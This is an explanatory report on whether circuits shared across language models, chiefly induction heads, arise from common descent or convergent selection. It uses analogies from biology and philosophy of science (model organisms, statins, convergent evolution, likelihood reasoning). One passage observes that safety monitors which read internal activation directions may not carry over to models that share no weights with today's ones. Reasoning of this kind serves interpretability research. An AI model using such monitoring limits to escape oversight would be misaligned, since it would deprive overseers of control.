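# Common descent and common selection pressure as explanations of shared mechanisms in AI systems

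## Two explanations for what AI models have in common

Researchers often find the same small mechanisms doing the same jobs in language models that differ in size, developer and date. There are two broad explanations. Under *common descent*, the models share code, weights, training data or a teacher model, and they got the mechanism, or whatever caused it, from that shared source. Under *convergence*, models that start separately arrive at the same solution because they are trained on similar problems. The choice between these explanations matters most for systems that do not exist yet. A system developed separately may lack a mechanism that today's models took from a common source, but it will probably have the mechanism if training on the task favors it.

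A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its *architecture* is the fixed plan of operations it applies to the text, and its *weights* are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, used in those operations. In *pretraining*, developers start from random weights and run the model over a huge body of text. After each batch of text, gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. *Fine-tuning* continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of examples, such as the replies of a helpful assistant. A *mechanism* here means the parts of a model and their interactions that produce a given behavior. Training produces these mechanisms, and nobody writes them by hand. A *circuit* is a small set of connected components that carries out one identifiable computation.

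### The induction circuit

Suppose a text mentions "Ines Okafor" and, two pages later, "Ines" again. "Okafor" is a good guess for the next word, even for a model whose training data never included the name. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, make this guess using two parts, called attention heads, that work together.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text, and each layer adds its results to that list. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector *q* for the current position and a key vector *k* for that position and every earlier one. The weight it gives to a position is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the length of the vectors, so a position whose key matches the query gets most of the weight. The head then copies information from the positions in proportion to their weights.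 Treating each name as one token, the circuit works like this:

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* gives most of its weight to the position just before the current one. At "Okafor" it adds a trace of the preceding token, "Ines".
2. In a later layer, an *induction head* computes its keys from the updated lists. The key at "Okafor" now carries the information "preceded by Ines".
3. At the second "Ines", the induction head's query encodes the current token. It matches the key at "Okafor", and the weight goes there.
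4. The induction head copies the token it finds at that position and raises the model's score for "Okafor" as the next word.

The link between the two heads is called K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's key, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Neither head can do the job alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), the pair is sufficient in a two-layer, attention-only transformer; larger models involve more parts, but the principle is the same.

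Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave a working definition of an induction head that later studies still use. They feed a model a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. An attention head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be completing a phrase it memorized. Olsson and colleagues also followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form early in models of every size with more than one layer.

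Later work keeps finding induction heads wherever people look for them in transformers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covers, with attention scores between 0.87 and 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.01. Switching off the head damaged copying, but switching off the layer's other main component, a block that processes each position separately, did about as much damage or more, so copying does not depend on the heads alone. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) traces the behavior to three or four heads in each of three models with about a billion parameters. In one of them, OLMo 1B, removing three heads cut accuracy on a synthetic copying test from 1.00% to 0.05%, while removing random heads from the same layers raised it. Accuracy was low even before the heads were removed, however, and in another of the models, OLMoE,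 removing the circuit hurt only 1.4 times as much as removing random heads.

The circuit certainly helps models predict text, which could explain why so many have it. Godey and Artzi (2026) found in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of tokens in a widely used web corpus had already appeared within the preceding few thousand tokens, so a model that can look up what followed last time will predict better. But the models are also related. At least two of the eight small ones belong to the Pythia suite, whose members share their training data, and all the transformers descend from one design that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. Counting models that have the circuit cannot by itself distinguish the two explanations.

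### Homology and analogy

In biology, *homology* is similarity that species inherited from a common ancestor, and *analogy* is similarity that evolved separately because the species faced similar demands. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, applies these terms to AI. It gives examples from brains first. The optic tectum of the zebrafish and the superior colliculus of humans are homologous, whereas the learning centers of flies and mammals may have arisen independently. Among artificial networks, it treats ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two sizes of one image-recognition design, as homologues. It treats convolutional networks and vision transformers, which classify images by quite different computations, as analogues.

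The article proposes building its family tree of architectures from how similar their structures are. But homology means shared ancestry, and two structures can closely resemble each other without it, as in convergence. Because resemblance is what needs explaining, this report corrects the approach by defining both explanations by history alone. Common descent means that two models have a mechanism because both got it, or its causes, from the same source. Convergence means that separate lineages reached it independently. A *lineage* is a chain of models linked by copied code, weights, data or model-generated text.

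### How AI models inherit

Models share mechanisms most directly through copied weights. When a developer fine-tunes a finished model, the copy starts with all of the original's circuits and mostly keeps them. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) compares induction scores in four model families before and after the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an instruction follower. The average score moved by only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b. Llama and Mistral scored higher before tuning, Gemma scored higher after it, and Qwen hardly changed.

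Reused code passes on mechanisms less directly. It carries the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and settings such as the learning rate. These can influence whether an induction circuit forms, but they don't contain one. Developers also draw on a limited number of public text collections, and this shared training data has a similarly indirect effect.

The remaining route is *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The student copies no weights, but it can pick up the teacher's habits from the text. Distillation can also happen by accident, because web text now contains a good deal of writing by language models, and a model trained on it inherits from models that nobody chose as teachers.

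These lineages merge as well as branch. An animal species normally has one parent species, so a tree describes its ancestry fairly well, but a model can have many parents of different kinds. Godey and Artzi's models, for example, follow the training recipe of an earlier model, SmolLM2. Their pretraining text comes from FineWeb-Edu and their fine-tuning examples from Tulu-3, which other teams put together. The component that gives the models their name goes back to a 2015 idea called pointer networks. Developers sometimes also average the weights of two fine-tuned models. The closest parallel in nature is bacteria, which pass genes between unrelated strains. Because lineages merge, researchers who draw family trees of released models have to simplify. Two models can also be closely related through one ingredient but unrelated through others, so explaining a shared mechanism by common descent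 requires asking which ingredient the models share and whether it could have produced the mechanism.

### Two kinds of selection

Convergence needs something that pushes separate lineages the same way. In AI two different processes do so.

One kind of selection operates inside a single training run, where gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces prediction error on the training data. Calling this "selection" stretches the biological word, because gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, with no population of competing models and no reproduction. The analogy holds in that the outcome depends on what the environment rewards. *Selection pressure* here means what training rewards, given the task, the objective and the regularities of the data.

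The other process runs over years, between training runs, as developers try designs, keep those that do well and drop the rest. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) treats this literally as evolution, with new design choices as variation, benchmark results as selection, and citation and code reuse as heredity. He collected 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or altered one component of a design. Among the 568 outright removals, 68% made the model worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. This is consistent with developers having mostly kept what helps. Spiro also lists fourteen architectural features, including attention, that he counts as invented independently three to five times.

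Two problems weaken the second finding. Spiro's strictest count requires that the papers come from different application areas and share no authors, but researchers also read papers from neighboring fields and can pick up ideas from them. In addition, a language model extracted 795 of the 935 experiments, and these differ noticeably from the ones collected by hand.

Gradient descent optimizes only the training objective, but developers choosing a design also consider cost, speed on available chips and compatibility with existing software. A design can therefore spread for reasons unrelated to any mechanism that training builds inside it. If all models of a popular design share a mechanism, that mechanism may be common because the design is popular.

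### Where data and architecture belong

Shared training data could be seen as either common descent or selection pressure. Two models that learn from the same corpus have inherited something from a common source, but the corpus is also the environment in which gradient descent works. Without a rule for classifying training data, supporters of either explanation could count every result as evidence for their own.

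Anything in the training data that is peculiar to one corpus, or was written by another model, counts here as inherited. Regularities that any corpus of the same kind would contain count as selection pressure. A mechanism therefore counts as a product of selection pressure if it would still have formed had a second team independently gathered its own text for the same purpose.

Induction heads pass this test rather well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 small transformers on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities. *Frequency* is how often a token A turns up again after an earlier pair AB. *Reliability* is how often B follows when it does. The heads formed only when both were high enough, and the boundary the researchers fitted is roughly

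reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

If one token in ten completes such a return of A, B has to follow about 37% of the time, compared with about 89% if only one in a hundred does. Reliability matters more than frequency. The models had two layers and saw short sequences, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large systems. But the rule depends on frequency and reliability, and neither is specific to a particular corpus, since people repeat names and phrases in any large collection of ordinary text.

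In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which samples in a real text corpus contributed most to the formation of induction heads in four small Pythia models. They then retrained the models with those samples removed or duplicated. Removal slowed the heads' formation and duplication sped it up. Because the heads eventually reached comparable strength in both cases, Chen, Luo and Pan concluded that their formation is a "collective property" of the training distribution. One of the influential samples was a meaningless string, "Aczg", repeated many times. If two models both react oddly to "Aczg" itself, they inherited that reaction from their corpus, whereas the pressure to form induction heads comes from repetition, which every corpus contains.

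Applying the rule takes judgment, because "of the kind" can be read narrowly or broadly. Much of the influential text in Chen and colleagues' study was LaTeX and XML, which are full of repeated markup. Any crawl of today's web contains plenty of such markup. Transcribed conversation would not, though it has other kinds of repetition. The selection pressure will affect more new lineages when a wider class of data shares the regularity.

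A reused architecture is inherited, since someone copied the design, but it contains no trained circuit. It limits the solutions that training can reach. For example, a one-layer transformer does not form the two-step induction circuit, because the second head needs the output of the first.

Godey and Artzi's experiment shows how strong such constraints can be. They gave a transformer an extra output component that can point at an earlier token and copy it directly, while the data and the need to copy stayed the same. On a standard test, their models with 1.7 billion parameters had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary versions, and they copied better. The new component had taken over much of the copying, so a mechanism can become rarer even when the pressure for its function is unchanged. The component also made training faster, which is the sort of advantage that leads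 developers to adopt a design.

Mamba, a state space model, is a more radical change. It has no attention heads; it reads text in order and updates a compact running summary. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, nevertheless found an induction circuit in it. A short convolution, which blends each token with its immediate neighbors, does the job of the previous-token head. Their Mamba model and the transformer they compared it with had been trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer, which could partly explain the similarity. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, reached the same result on a synthetic lookup task, where a shared web corpus cannot be the reason. They also found that several other state space models seem to form the needed association only at the last step, in a single layer. The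 task evidently leads different designs to the same function, but the design strongly affects how they carry it out.

### Origin and maintenance

The two explanations are largely compatible, because where a trait came from is a separate question from what maintains it now. For example, apes and Old World monkeys inherited three-color vision from a common ancestor, and selection has since removed many of the mutations that would have broken it. Evidence for one of these claims does not count against the other.

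A fine-tuned model inherits its induction circuit from the base model through copied weights. If the fine-tuning examples are also full of repetition, gradient descent continues to reinforce the circuit. When a model is instead pretrained from random weights, gradient descent builds the circuit from scratch. That circuit isn't copied from another model, but the architecture, corpus and settings that produced it are derived from earlier ones.

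In animals, a trait that selection no longer maintains tends to decay because mutations keep occurring. Model weights don't mutate, so a circuit that fine-tuning neither rewards nor disturbs can persist, though it may degrade somewhat when training changes other parts of the model or shrinks all weights a little, as many training recipes do. A mechanism's survival through several generations of copied weights is therefore poor evidence that anything still selects for it.

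Predictions about new lineages are also difficult because selection pressure strong enough to maintain a mechanism may be too weak to create one, and a new lineage has to create it from nothing. Whether we can infer anything about unexamined models from those studied so far is a problem of extrapolation, which biologists have faced for far longer than AI researchers.

### What counts as the same circuit

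All of this depends on being able to tell when two models have "the same" mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five senses in which two circuits can correspond. The induction circuit corresponds well across models in some of these senses and poorly in others.

| Sense | What has to match | The induction circuit |
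|---|---|---|
| Function | The parts do the same job | Matches across transformers of many sizes, and in Mamba |
| Development | The parts form at a similar point in training | Depends on training settings more than on model size |
| Position | The parts sit in the same layers, or at a similar relative depth | Varies between model families |
| Relations | The parts connect to other parts in the same way | Matches across transformers; Mamba replaces the first head with a convolution |
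| Configuration | The parts occupy the same region or shape in the space of weights or activity | Little reason to expect a match unless the weights were copied |

Trott thinks a shared function is probably the only similarity strictly required to say that two circuits do the same thing. Other similarities, such as when and where the circuits form, add information but need not agree. In his test, previous-token heads in separately trained Pythia models formed at closely matching times, but their locations matched much less closely.

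The senses also differ in how strongly a match suggests common ancestry. For development, Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training tokens before induction heads appear grows with the batch size (how many sequences the model processes per update) raised to the power 0.63, and with the sequence length raised to the power 0.38. Doubling the batch size thus delays the heads by about 55%, counted in tokens. Two models may therefore form these heads at the same point in training because one team copied the other's settings. A match in configuration suggests ancestry more strongly. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves a transformer's behavior unchanged, so the task does not push separate runs toward the same arrangement. When two models do share an arrangement, copied weights are the natural explanation to suspect. A match in function is much weaker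 evidence of copying, because many arrangements can do the same job.

Whether new lineages will keep today's mechanisms therefore depends on what "the same" means. If it refers to function, the evidence on induction already favors yes for any system that has to predict repetitive text. If it refers to relations, Mamba is a partial exception today, and Godey and Artzi's models show that a modest design change can move the computation elsewhere in the model. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge too, and they find the weak version better supported. Function is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a future model will copy from its context. A safety monitor that reads particular directions in a model's internal activity works only if the configuration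 carries over as well, which is the hardest kind of match to count on in a system that shares no weights with today's models.

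## How biologists justify inferences from one species to another

Biologists often learn about one species by studying another. They test new drugs on rats and monkeys before giving them to people, and they worked out how nerves fire largely from squid, whose giant nerve fibers are easy to handle. The species they experiment on is the *model organism*, and the species they want to know about is the *target*. Predicting the mechanisms of a future AI system from those of today's systems is the same kind of inference. Biologists justify such inferences in several ways, only some of which depend on shared ancestry.

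### The extrapolator's circle

A result in rats is evidence about humans only if the two species are alike in the respects that produce the result. To check this, it seems we would have to study the mechanism in humans, and if we could do that we wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

The simplest response, which Steel calls *simple induction*, is to assume that two species are alike until someone finds a relevant difference. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, that this makes extrapolation easiest when people know least about the two species, because they then know of few differences between them. It also gives no guidance once a difference is found. Expecting the next transformer to have induction heads because the last dozen had them is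 also simple induction, unless there is another reason to think the next one is similar.

Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. It is meant to meet two demands that *Models and mechanisms* makes of any account of extrapolation: the inference has to work even though the model organism and the target differ in relevant ways, and with limited information about the target. Suppose a cause X produces an effect Y through the stages X → A → B → C → Y. If A and B affect Y only through C, then C is a bottleneck, and differences at A or B matter to Y only if they change C. A researcher who shows that C behaves similarly in both species, and that the path from C to Y is also similar, does not need to examine A and B.

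Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by molds. Scientists knew that it causes cancer in rats and that people exposed to it get cancer more often, but the human correlation could have had another cause, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Experiments had also failed to find the effect in mice. Toxicologists therefore needed to know whether humans were more like rats or more like mice, and they compared the stages they could observe:

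1. The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. The first runs similarly in all three species, and faster in mice.
2. The second phase makes the product harmless. It works extremely well in mice but not in rats or humans.
3. In rat liver cells, the product that remains binds to DNA wherever the base guanine occurs.
4. Such cells have unusually many mutations that turn guanine-cytosine pairs into adenine-thymine pairs. Researchers saw these mutations in living rats and in cultured cells, including human ones.
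5. Rats exposed to aflatoxin had the same mutations in activated cancer-causing genes, and unexposed rats did not.

The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, and the toxicologists established this without giving aflatoxin to people. Human cells also had more of the DNA damage than rat cells, so the effect in rats might be a lower bound for the effect in people. Trott cautions that this compares human cells in a dish with cells in living rats.

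Someone who had compared only the first phase would have expected mice to be the most vulnerable. The method works only if researchers compare the stages where species are likely to differ, and toxicologists already knew that differences in metabolism often determine whether a chemical causes cancer. Researchers who study AI models have far less experience of where two systems are likely to differ, so they have more difficulty escaping the circle.

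### Inference from ancestry

For comparative process tracing, biologists must examine some part of the target, and sometimes they can examine almost none of it. The colossal squid, for example, lives in the deep sea, and biologists have no live specimens whose metabolism they could measure. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, use the squid to illustrate an inference from ancestry. Biologists first look at a trait in the target's relatives and infer that the ancestor they share with the target had it. They then infer that the target has the trait too, on the assumption that it was kept.

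The biologists Rosa and Seibel estimated the colossal squid's metabolic rate from measurements of smaller squid in the same family. By this estimate the animal needs far less food than other top predators of the southern oceans. They concluded that it probably floats and waits for prey instead of chasing it.

Rosa and Seibel could skip the direct comparison because heredity copies traits with high fidelity, so a trait tends to persist unless something changes it. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* adds that descent limits how far two species can diverge, since evolution has to modify the ancestral form piece by piece and every intermediate must survive. Traits that evolved separately would probably differ more. Levy and Currie expect inferences between species to be safest for basic mechanisms, which change least. For example, yeast is only distantly related to us, but it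 has two counterparts of the human gene for HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme needed to make cholesterol. Researchers have used yeast to study what cholesterol drugs do inside cells, even though yeast makes a different end product from cholesterol.

Levy and Currie distinguish ancestry from what they call circumstantial evidence. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed in squid that a nerve impulse arises as the cell membrane lets sodium and potassium through in turn. They suggested that the mechanism was much the same in other organisms, because changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects in tissue from frogs, crustaceans and even algae. A rough similarity across many species supported a detailed claim they had tested mainly in one. They did not mention ancestors in this argument, so AI researchers could use it for unrelated systems.

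Levy and Currie think the inference from ancestry is nearly unique to biology. Fine-tuned AI models are an exception, since copying weights is even more faithful than heredity. But a model trained from new random weights inherits a design and perhaps some data, and neither contains the mechanism. The mixed parentage of AI models weakens the inference further. Gene exchange weakens it among bacteria too, which is why some microbiologists distrust generalizations from *E. coli*.

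How far a result extends is a separate question from why it extends. In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) distinguish the *representational target*, which is the phenomenon under study, from the *representational scope*, which is the range of organisms to which researchers apply the result. When physiologists study breathing in frogs to learn about mammals, breathing is the target and mammals are the scope. At the start of a project the scope is often a "promissory note", an assumption that the project does not check. Claims that induction heads are universal often don't state whether the scope is all transformers, all systems that predict text, or something wider.

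Ankeny and Leonelli also object to relying so heavily on ancestry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), they argue that ancestry describes the organisms but leaves out how scientists work with them. Laboratories breed out natural variation, exchange standardized strains and keep shared databases, which affects what an organism can represent. A highly standardized animal can be a worse guide to other animals, and some biomedical researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again for this reason. The objection is sound, but it limits the inference from ancestry without refuting it. A mouse is equally related to us whether or not it grew up in a clean cage, but the cage may change what we can learn from its immune system. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem because they often work on small open models such as the Pythia suite,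 partly for convenience.

### Agreement among dissimilar species

*Robustness* reasoning works best with species that are as different as possible. If they all respond the same way, the response probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any of them. Suppose each species has a one-in-five chance of misleading us because of some oddity. If the oddities are independent, the chance that three species all mislead us is 1 in 125. If the three share the same oddity, the chance is still one in five, however many animals we test.

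The link between cholesterol and heart disease first gained support from animal experiments. In 1913 the Russian pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow fed pure cholesterol to rabbits, and they developed atherosclerosis, a thickening and hardening of the artery walls. Other scientists largely rejected or ignored the finding at the time (Endo, 2010, *A historical perspective on the discovery of statins*). Later experimenters reproduced it in other species, though rats and dogs were resistant. Nobody yet understood how the disease worked in any of these animals, but it appeared in so many dissimilar species that humans probably had the mechanism too. Large population studies later found more heart attacks among people with high cholesterol.

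Biologists also need to explain the exceptions, one of which nearly ended the development of statins, now the standard drugs for lowering cholesterol. In 1973 Akira Endo and his colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated the first statin, compactin, from a mold. Compactin resembles HMG-CoA, the substance on which the enzyme HMG-CoA reductase acts, and slows the production of cholesterol by competing with it for the enzyme. The drug worked very well in cultured mammalian cells, but when Sankyo's biologists fed it to rats for seven days in 1974, the rats' cholesterol did not fall. The British company Beecham discovered compactin independently and got no further with it, also because of its results in rats.

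Endo's group spent two years finding out why repeated doses of compactin did not lower cholesterol in rats. A single dose lowered it three to eight hours later, but with repeated doses the liver produced eight to ten times as much of the enzyme that compactin blocks, which canceled the drug's effect. (A later review, *Statins*, instead attributes the failure to the rats' low levels of LDL, the "bad" cholesterol.) Endo reasoned that the drug should work in species with a weaker response. In 1976 a colleague let him try compactin on laying hens, and their cholesterol fell by half in a month. It also fell in dogs and monkeys. In 1978 a physician gave the drug to an 18-year-old woman with a severe inherited form of high cholesterol, and her level dropped from 1,000 to about 700 milligrams per deciliter. She had side effects that disappeared when she stopped taking it. In eight further patients,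 cholesterol fell by roughly 30% on average.

Closer ancestry did not reliably make a species a better guide to humans. Monkeys, our closest relatives among these animals, gave the right result. Rats gave the wrong one, even though they are more closely related to us than dogs are, and much more closely than hens, and both of those species gave the right one.

### Masking

In the rats, compactin blocked its enzyme just as it does in people, but the liver's response offset the effect. Philosophers call this *masking*. A second mechanism links the same cause to the same effect and cancels, weakens or reverses what the first one does. Evidence that two species share a mechanism is therefore not enough to show that they will respond alike.

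Masking is most dangerous when the second mechanism exists only in the target. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell has the same sequence in humans and in the monkeys that received the drug first. Doctors then gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had proved harmless in monkeys, and the volunteers suffered a cytokine storm, a runaway immune reaction. One proposed explanation is that the human cells that drove the storm carry CD28 but the corresponding monkey cells don't, so humans had both the mechanism studied in monkeys and another that responded to the same drug.

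Even a complete list of the mechanisms in the target species may not be enough to justify an inference. When Endo's group and two American researchers added compactin to cultured human cells, these cells also made much more of the enzyme. Humans thus have a version of the response that made the drug fail in rats, yet the drug works in patients. Its effect depends on how strong each mechanism is in the whole animal, which is hard to infer from ancestry. Testing in varied species helps more, provided that someone explains the failures as Endo did.

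The same problem can arise in AI models. Godey and Artzi added a pointer component to their transformers, and it does much of the copying that induction heads would otherwise do. If we found an induction head in such a model, we still would not know how the whole model copies, or what would happen if someone removed the head.

### Would evolution repeat itself?

Robustness reasoning does not explain why dissimilar species share a response. All animals have common ancestors, so rabbits, hens and monkeys may all have inherited it from one of them. This possibility hardly affects predictions about other animals, but it is very important for predictions about something outside the family tree, such as an AI system, because we have much reason to expect the response there only if it evolved independently in different species.

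Biologists disagree about how much of evolution would happen again. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal body plans appeared, and letting it run again. He thought luck had largely decided which early animals survived, and that every later development depended on the survivors. He concluded that a replay would produce a very different living world, almost certainly without humans.

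Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that surprisingly few outcomes are open to evolution and that the same ones recur. By his count, flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropod dinosaurs. Bacteria and archaea, the two groups of single-celled organisms without a nucleus, separately evolved rotating tails for swimming.

Conway Morris also addresses an experiment that seems to favor Gould. Richard Lenski's laboratory has evolved twelve initially identical populations of *E. coli* under the same conditions for tens of thousands of generations. After more than 30,000 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate through a chance sequence of mutations. Conway Morris accepts that this was luck but calls it "of only parochial relevance", since most other microbes can use citrate and wild *E. coli* can too. His reply is weakened by the fact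 that wild *E. coli* gets the ability from plasmids, small rings of DNA that pass between bacteria, so many of these strains may have acquired it from one another. He points out that the plasmids fall into at least two distinct classes, which suggests more than one origin, but far fewer origins than there are strains carrying the plasmids.

Part of the disagreement is about how precisely to describe an outcome. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount 2018) reviews the laboratory replays and finds that repetition is common when outcomes are defined broadly, for example as changes to the same gene rather than the same mutation. Gould accepted that swimming animals would tend to be streamlined anywhere, but he was interested in the details, which he thought depended on history.

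The other difficulty is deciding which repetitions are independent. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, argue that Gould's critics have counted too many repetitions as independent. On several Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards have separately evolved the same set of body types for the same habitats, and some biologists treat this as evidence against Gould. But the lizards all started with nearly the same system of embryonic development, which may have made those body types easy to reach. Sticklebacks in isolated glacial lakes repeatedly lost their pelvic armor through changes that switched off the same inherited gene, *Pitx1*. Powell and Mariscal call such cases *Gouldian repetition*. Biologists can use these cases to predict how sticklebacks will evolve in another lake, but can infer very little from them about animals with a different history.

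Powell and Mariscal propose judging each case by three properties. *Specificity* is how much detail the repeated outcomes share. *Independence* is how little they depend on inherited developmental machinery. *Scope* is how common the necessary conditions are. Flowers adapted to pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but they can evolve only where there are beetles. Image-forming eyes rank higher on all three properties. Vertebrates, mollusks and relatives of jellyfish all evolved eyes with a lens and retina, and the laws of optics are the same everywhere. These eyes still share some inheritance, since a gene called *Pax-6* helps start eye development in very different animals. Powell and Mariscal reply that *Pax-6* does not determine the structure of the eye, so it does not explain why the eyes are alike.

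By these standards, most of the transformers with induction heads resemble the *Anolis* lizards. The models were trained separately, but they all started from nearly the same design. Mamba's induction circuit is stronger evidence because it formed in a very different architecture.

Some AI alignment researchers want to use convergent evolution to forecast what advanced AI will be like. Where separate lineages arrived at the same solution, they suspect a selection pressure general enough to act on AI too, and their candidates include agency and intelligence. They caution that a pressure acts only on lineages already within its range. Sharks and dolphins both became streamlined because water resists them in the same way, but both already had backbones. Anyone applying such a case to AI has to work out what the animals already had in common and whether the AI system has it too. The researchers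 admit that this is often hard, and that some of the pressures may not act on AI. It is hard even for sharks and dolphins, because squid are also spindle-shaped but have no backbone, as Powell and Mariscal note. Whether the shape requires a backbone therefore depends on how precisely one describes it.

### Targets with no known common ancestor

The two-step inference from ancestry fails if a future AI system takes no weights or text from today's models, because they share no ancestor that had the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about using neural networks as stand-ins for animals, because without a shared evolutionary history, it is unclear which creatures the results should apply to.

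Comparative process tracing and circumstantial evidence do not require a common ancestor, but researchers must be able to examine the target. Once an AI system exists, they can test whether it copies from repeated random text and then look for the parts responsible. Before it exists, they know at most its planned data, objective and design, which all come at the beginning of the causal chain. In the aflatoxin case, rats and mice were alike in the first phase of metabolism but differed in the second, so a match at the beginning does not guarantee a match later.

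Robustness reasoning requires that the systems already studied differ from one another in the same ways that the new system will differ from them. Agreement among ten transformers trained on web text is almost no evidence about a system with a different architecture and different training data. A single result from a system that differs in both respects could be stronger evidence than results from ten more transformers.

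An argument from convergence needs the three premises that Powell and Mariscal identify behind the claim that evolution is repeatable: the problem arises widely, it has few good solutions, and the lineage can reach those solutions from where it starts. For induction, the first premise plausibly holds in any system that predicts ordinary text. Whether the second holds depends on how the solution is described. There may be few alternatives to looking up what followed last time, but Mamba's convolution and Godey and Artzi's pointer component show that there are several ways to build that lookup. The third premise fails for a transformer with only one layer.

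## What a shared mechanism shows about ancestry and about the next model

If a task has few good solutions and most lineages can reach them, finding the same solution in two models is poor evidence that the models are related. Darwin made the same point about animals in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). He wrote that useful adaptations are "almost valueless to the systematist", the biologist who works out how species are related, because distantly related animals can come to look alike by adapting to similar conditions. His example was the body shape and fin-like limbs of whales and fishes. The philosopher Sober, in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin*, contrasts the torpedo shape of sharks and dolphins with the tailbone that humans share with monkeys. Large swimming predators would probably evolve the torpedo shape whether or not they were related. The tailbone does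 nothing for humans, so the obvious explanation is that we and monkeys inherited it from a common ancestor.

Darwin's rule can't hold for every useful trait, though. Darwin himself cited the bones shared by a human hand, a bat's wing and a porpoise's fin as evidence of common ancestry, and those bones are useful. The genetic code, which cells use to translate genes into proteins, is essential to all living things, yet biologists count its near universality as strong evidence that all life is related. In *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, Sober and Steel (2015) worked out mathematically which useful traits are good evidence of common ancestry.

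### Weighing a match

They start from the *law of likelihood*, under which an observation favors one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. The likelihood ratio, Pr(observation | H1) / Pr(observation | H2), measures how strongly the observation favors H1 over H2. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way. The probability that H1 is true also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was before the observation.

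Here the observation is that two species both have some trait. The hypotheses are that they have a common ancestor and that they have separate ones. Sober and Steel make five assumptions:

- A species is equally likely to have the trait under either hypothesis.
- Given the ancestors' states, what happens in one lineage has no bearing on what happens in the other.
- None of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1.
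- Under separate ancestry, the states of the two ancestors are independent.
- An ancestor's having the trait changes the odds for its descendants in the same direction in both lineages.

For a trait that is either present or absent, a match therefore always favors common ancestry, whether the trait spread by selection or by chance. With more than two possible states, the last assumption can fail, and a match can then favor separate ancestry. In one of Sober and Steel's examples, one lineage readily evolves to state 2 from state 1 but not from state 3, while the other does so from state 3 but not from state 1. Ancestors are in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. If the two species share an ancestor, both can be in state 2 only if that ancestor was already in state 2, so the probability of this match is about 0.02. If they have separate ancestors, the probability is about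 0.51², or 0.26.

Two of the other assumptions hold less well for AI models. Developers prefer to copy models that work well, so a copied ancestor is more likely than average to have a useful mechanism. This makes a match stronger evidence of copying than the formulas below imply. But teams that start separately often read the same papers, so their starting points aren't independent, and a match is weaker evidence of copying.

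Let *p* be the probability that a species has the trait. If two species have separate ancestry, both have the trait with probability *p*². If they have a very recent common ancestor, one almost certainly has the trait whenever the other does, so both have it with probability close to *p*. The likelihood ratio in favor of common ancestry is therefore about 1/*p*, so rarer traits are stronger evidence for it.

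For older ancestors, Sober and Steel use a simple model of evolution. At random moments, on average *r* times per unit of time, a lineage redraws the trait, and each redraw produces the trait with probability *p* regardless of what the lineage had before. If the two species split *t* units of time ago, the path from one to the other through their ancestor has length 2*t*, and the chance of no redraw anywhere along it is e^(−2*rt*). The likelihood ratio for common over separate ancestry is then

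1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × e^(−2*rt*).

| Probability of the trait | Ratio at *rt* = 0 | Ratio at *rt* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| *p* = 0.01 | 100 | 37.4 |

When almost every species has the trait, a match is weak evidence of common ancestry, even between siblings, but weak evidence from many species can add up. If ten species all have a trait with *p* = 0.9, and their common ancestor would lie at *rt* = 0.5, the ratio for all ten together is between 1.7 and 2.4, depending on the shape of their family tree.

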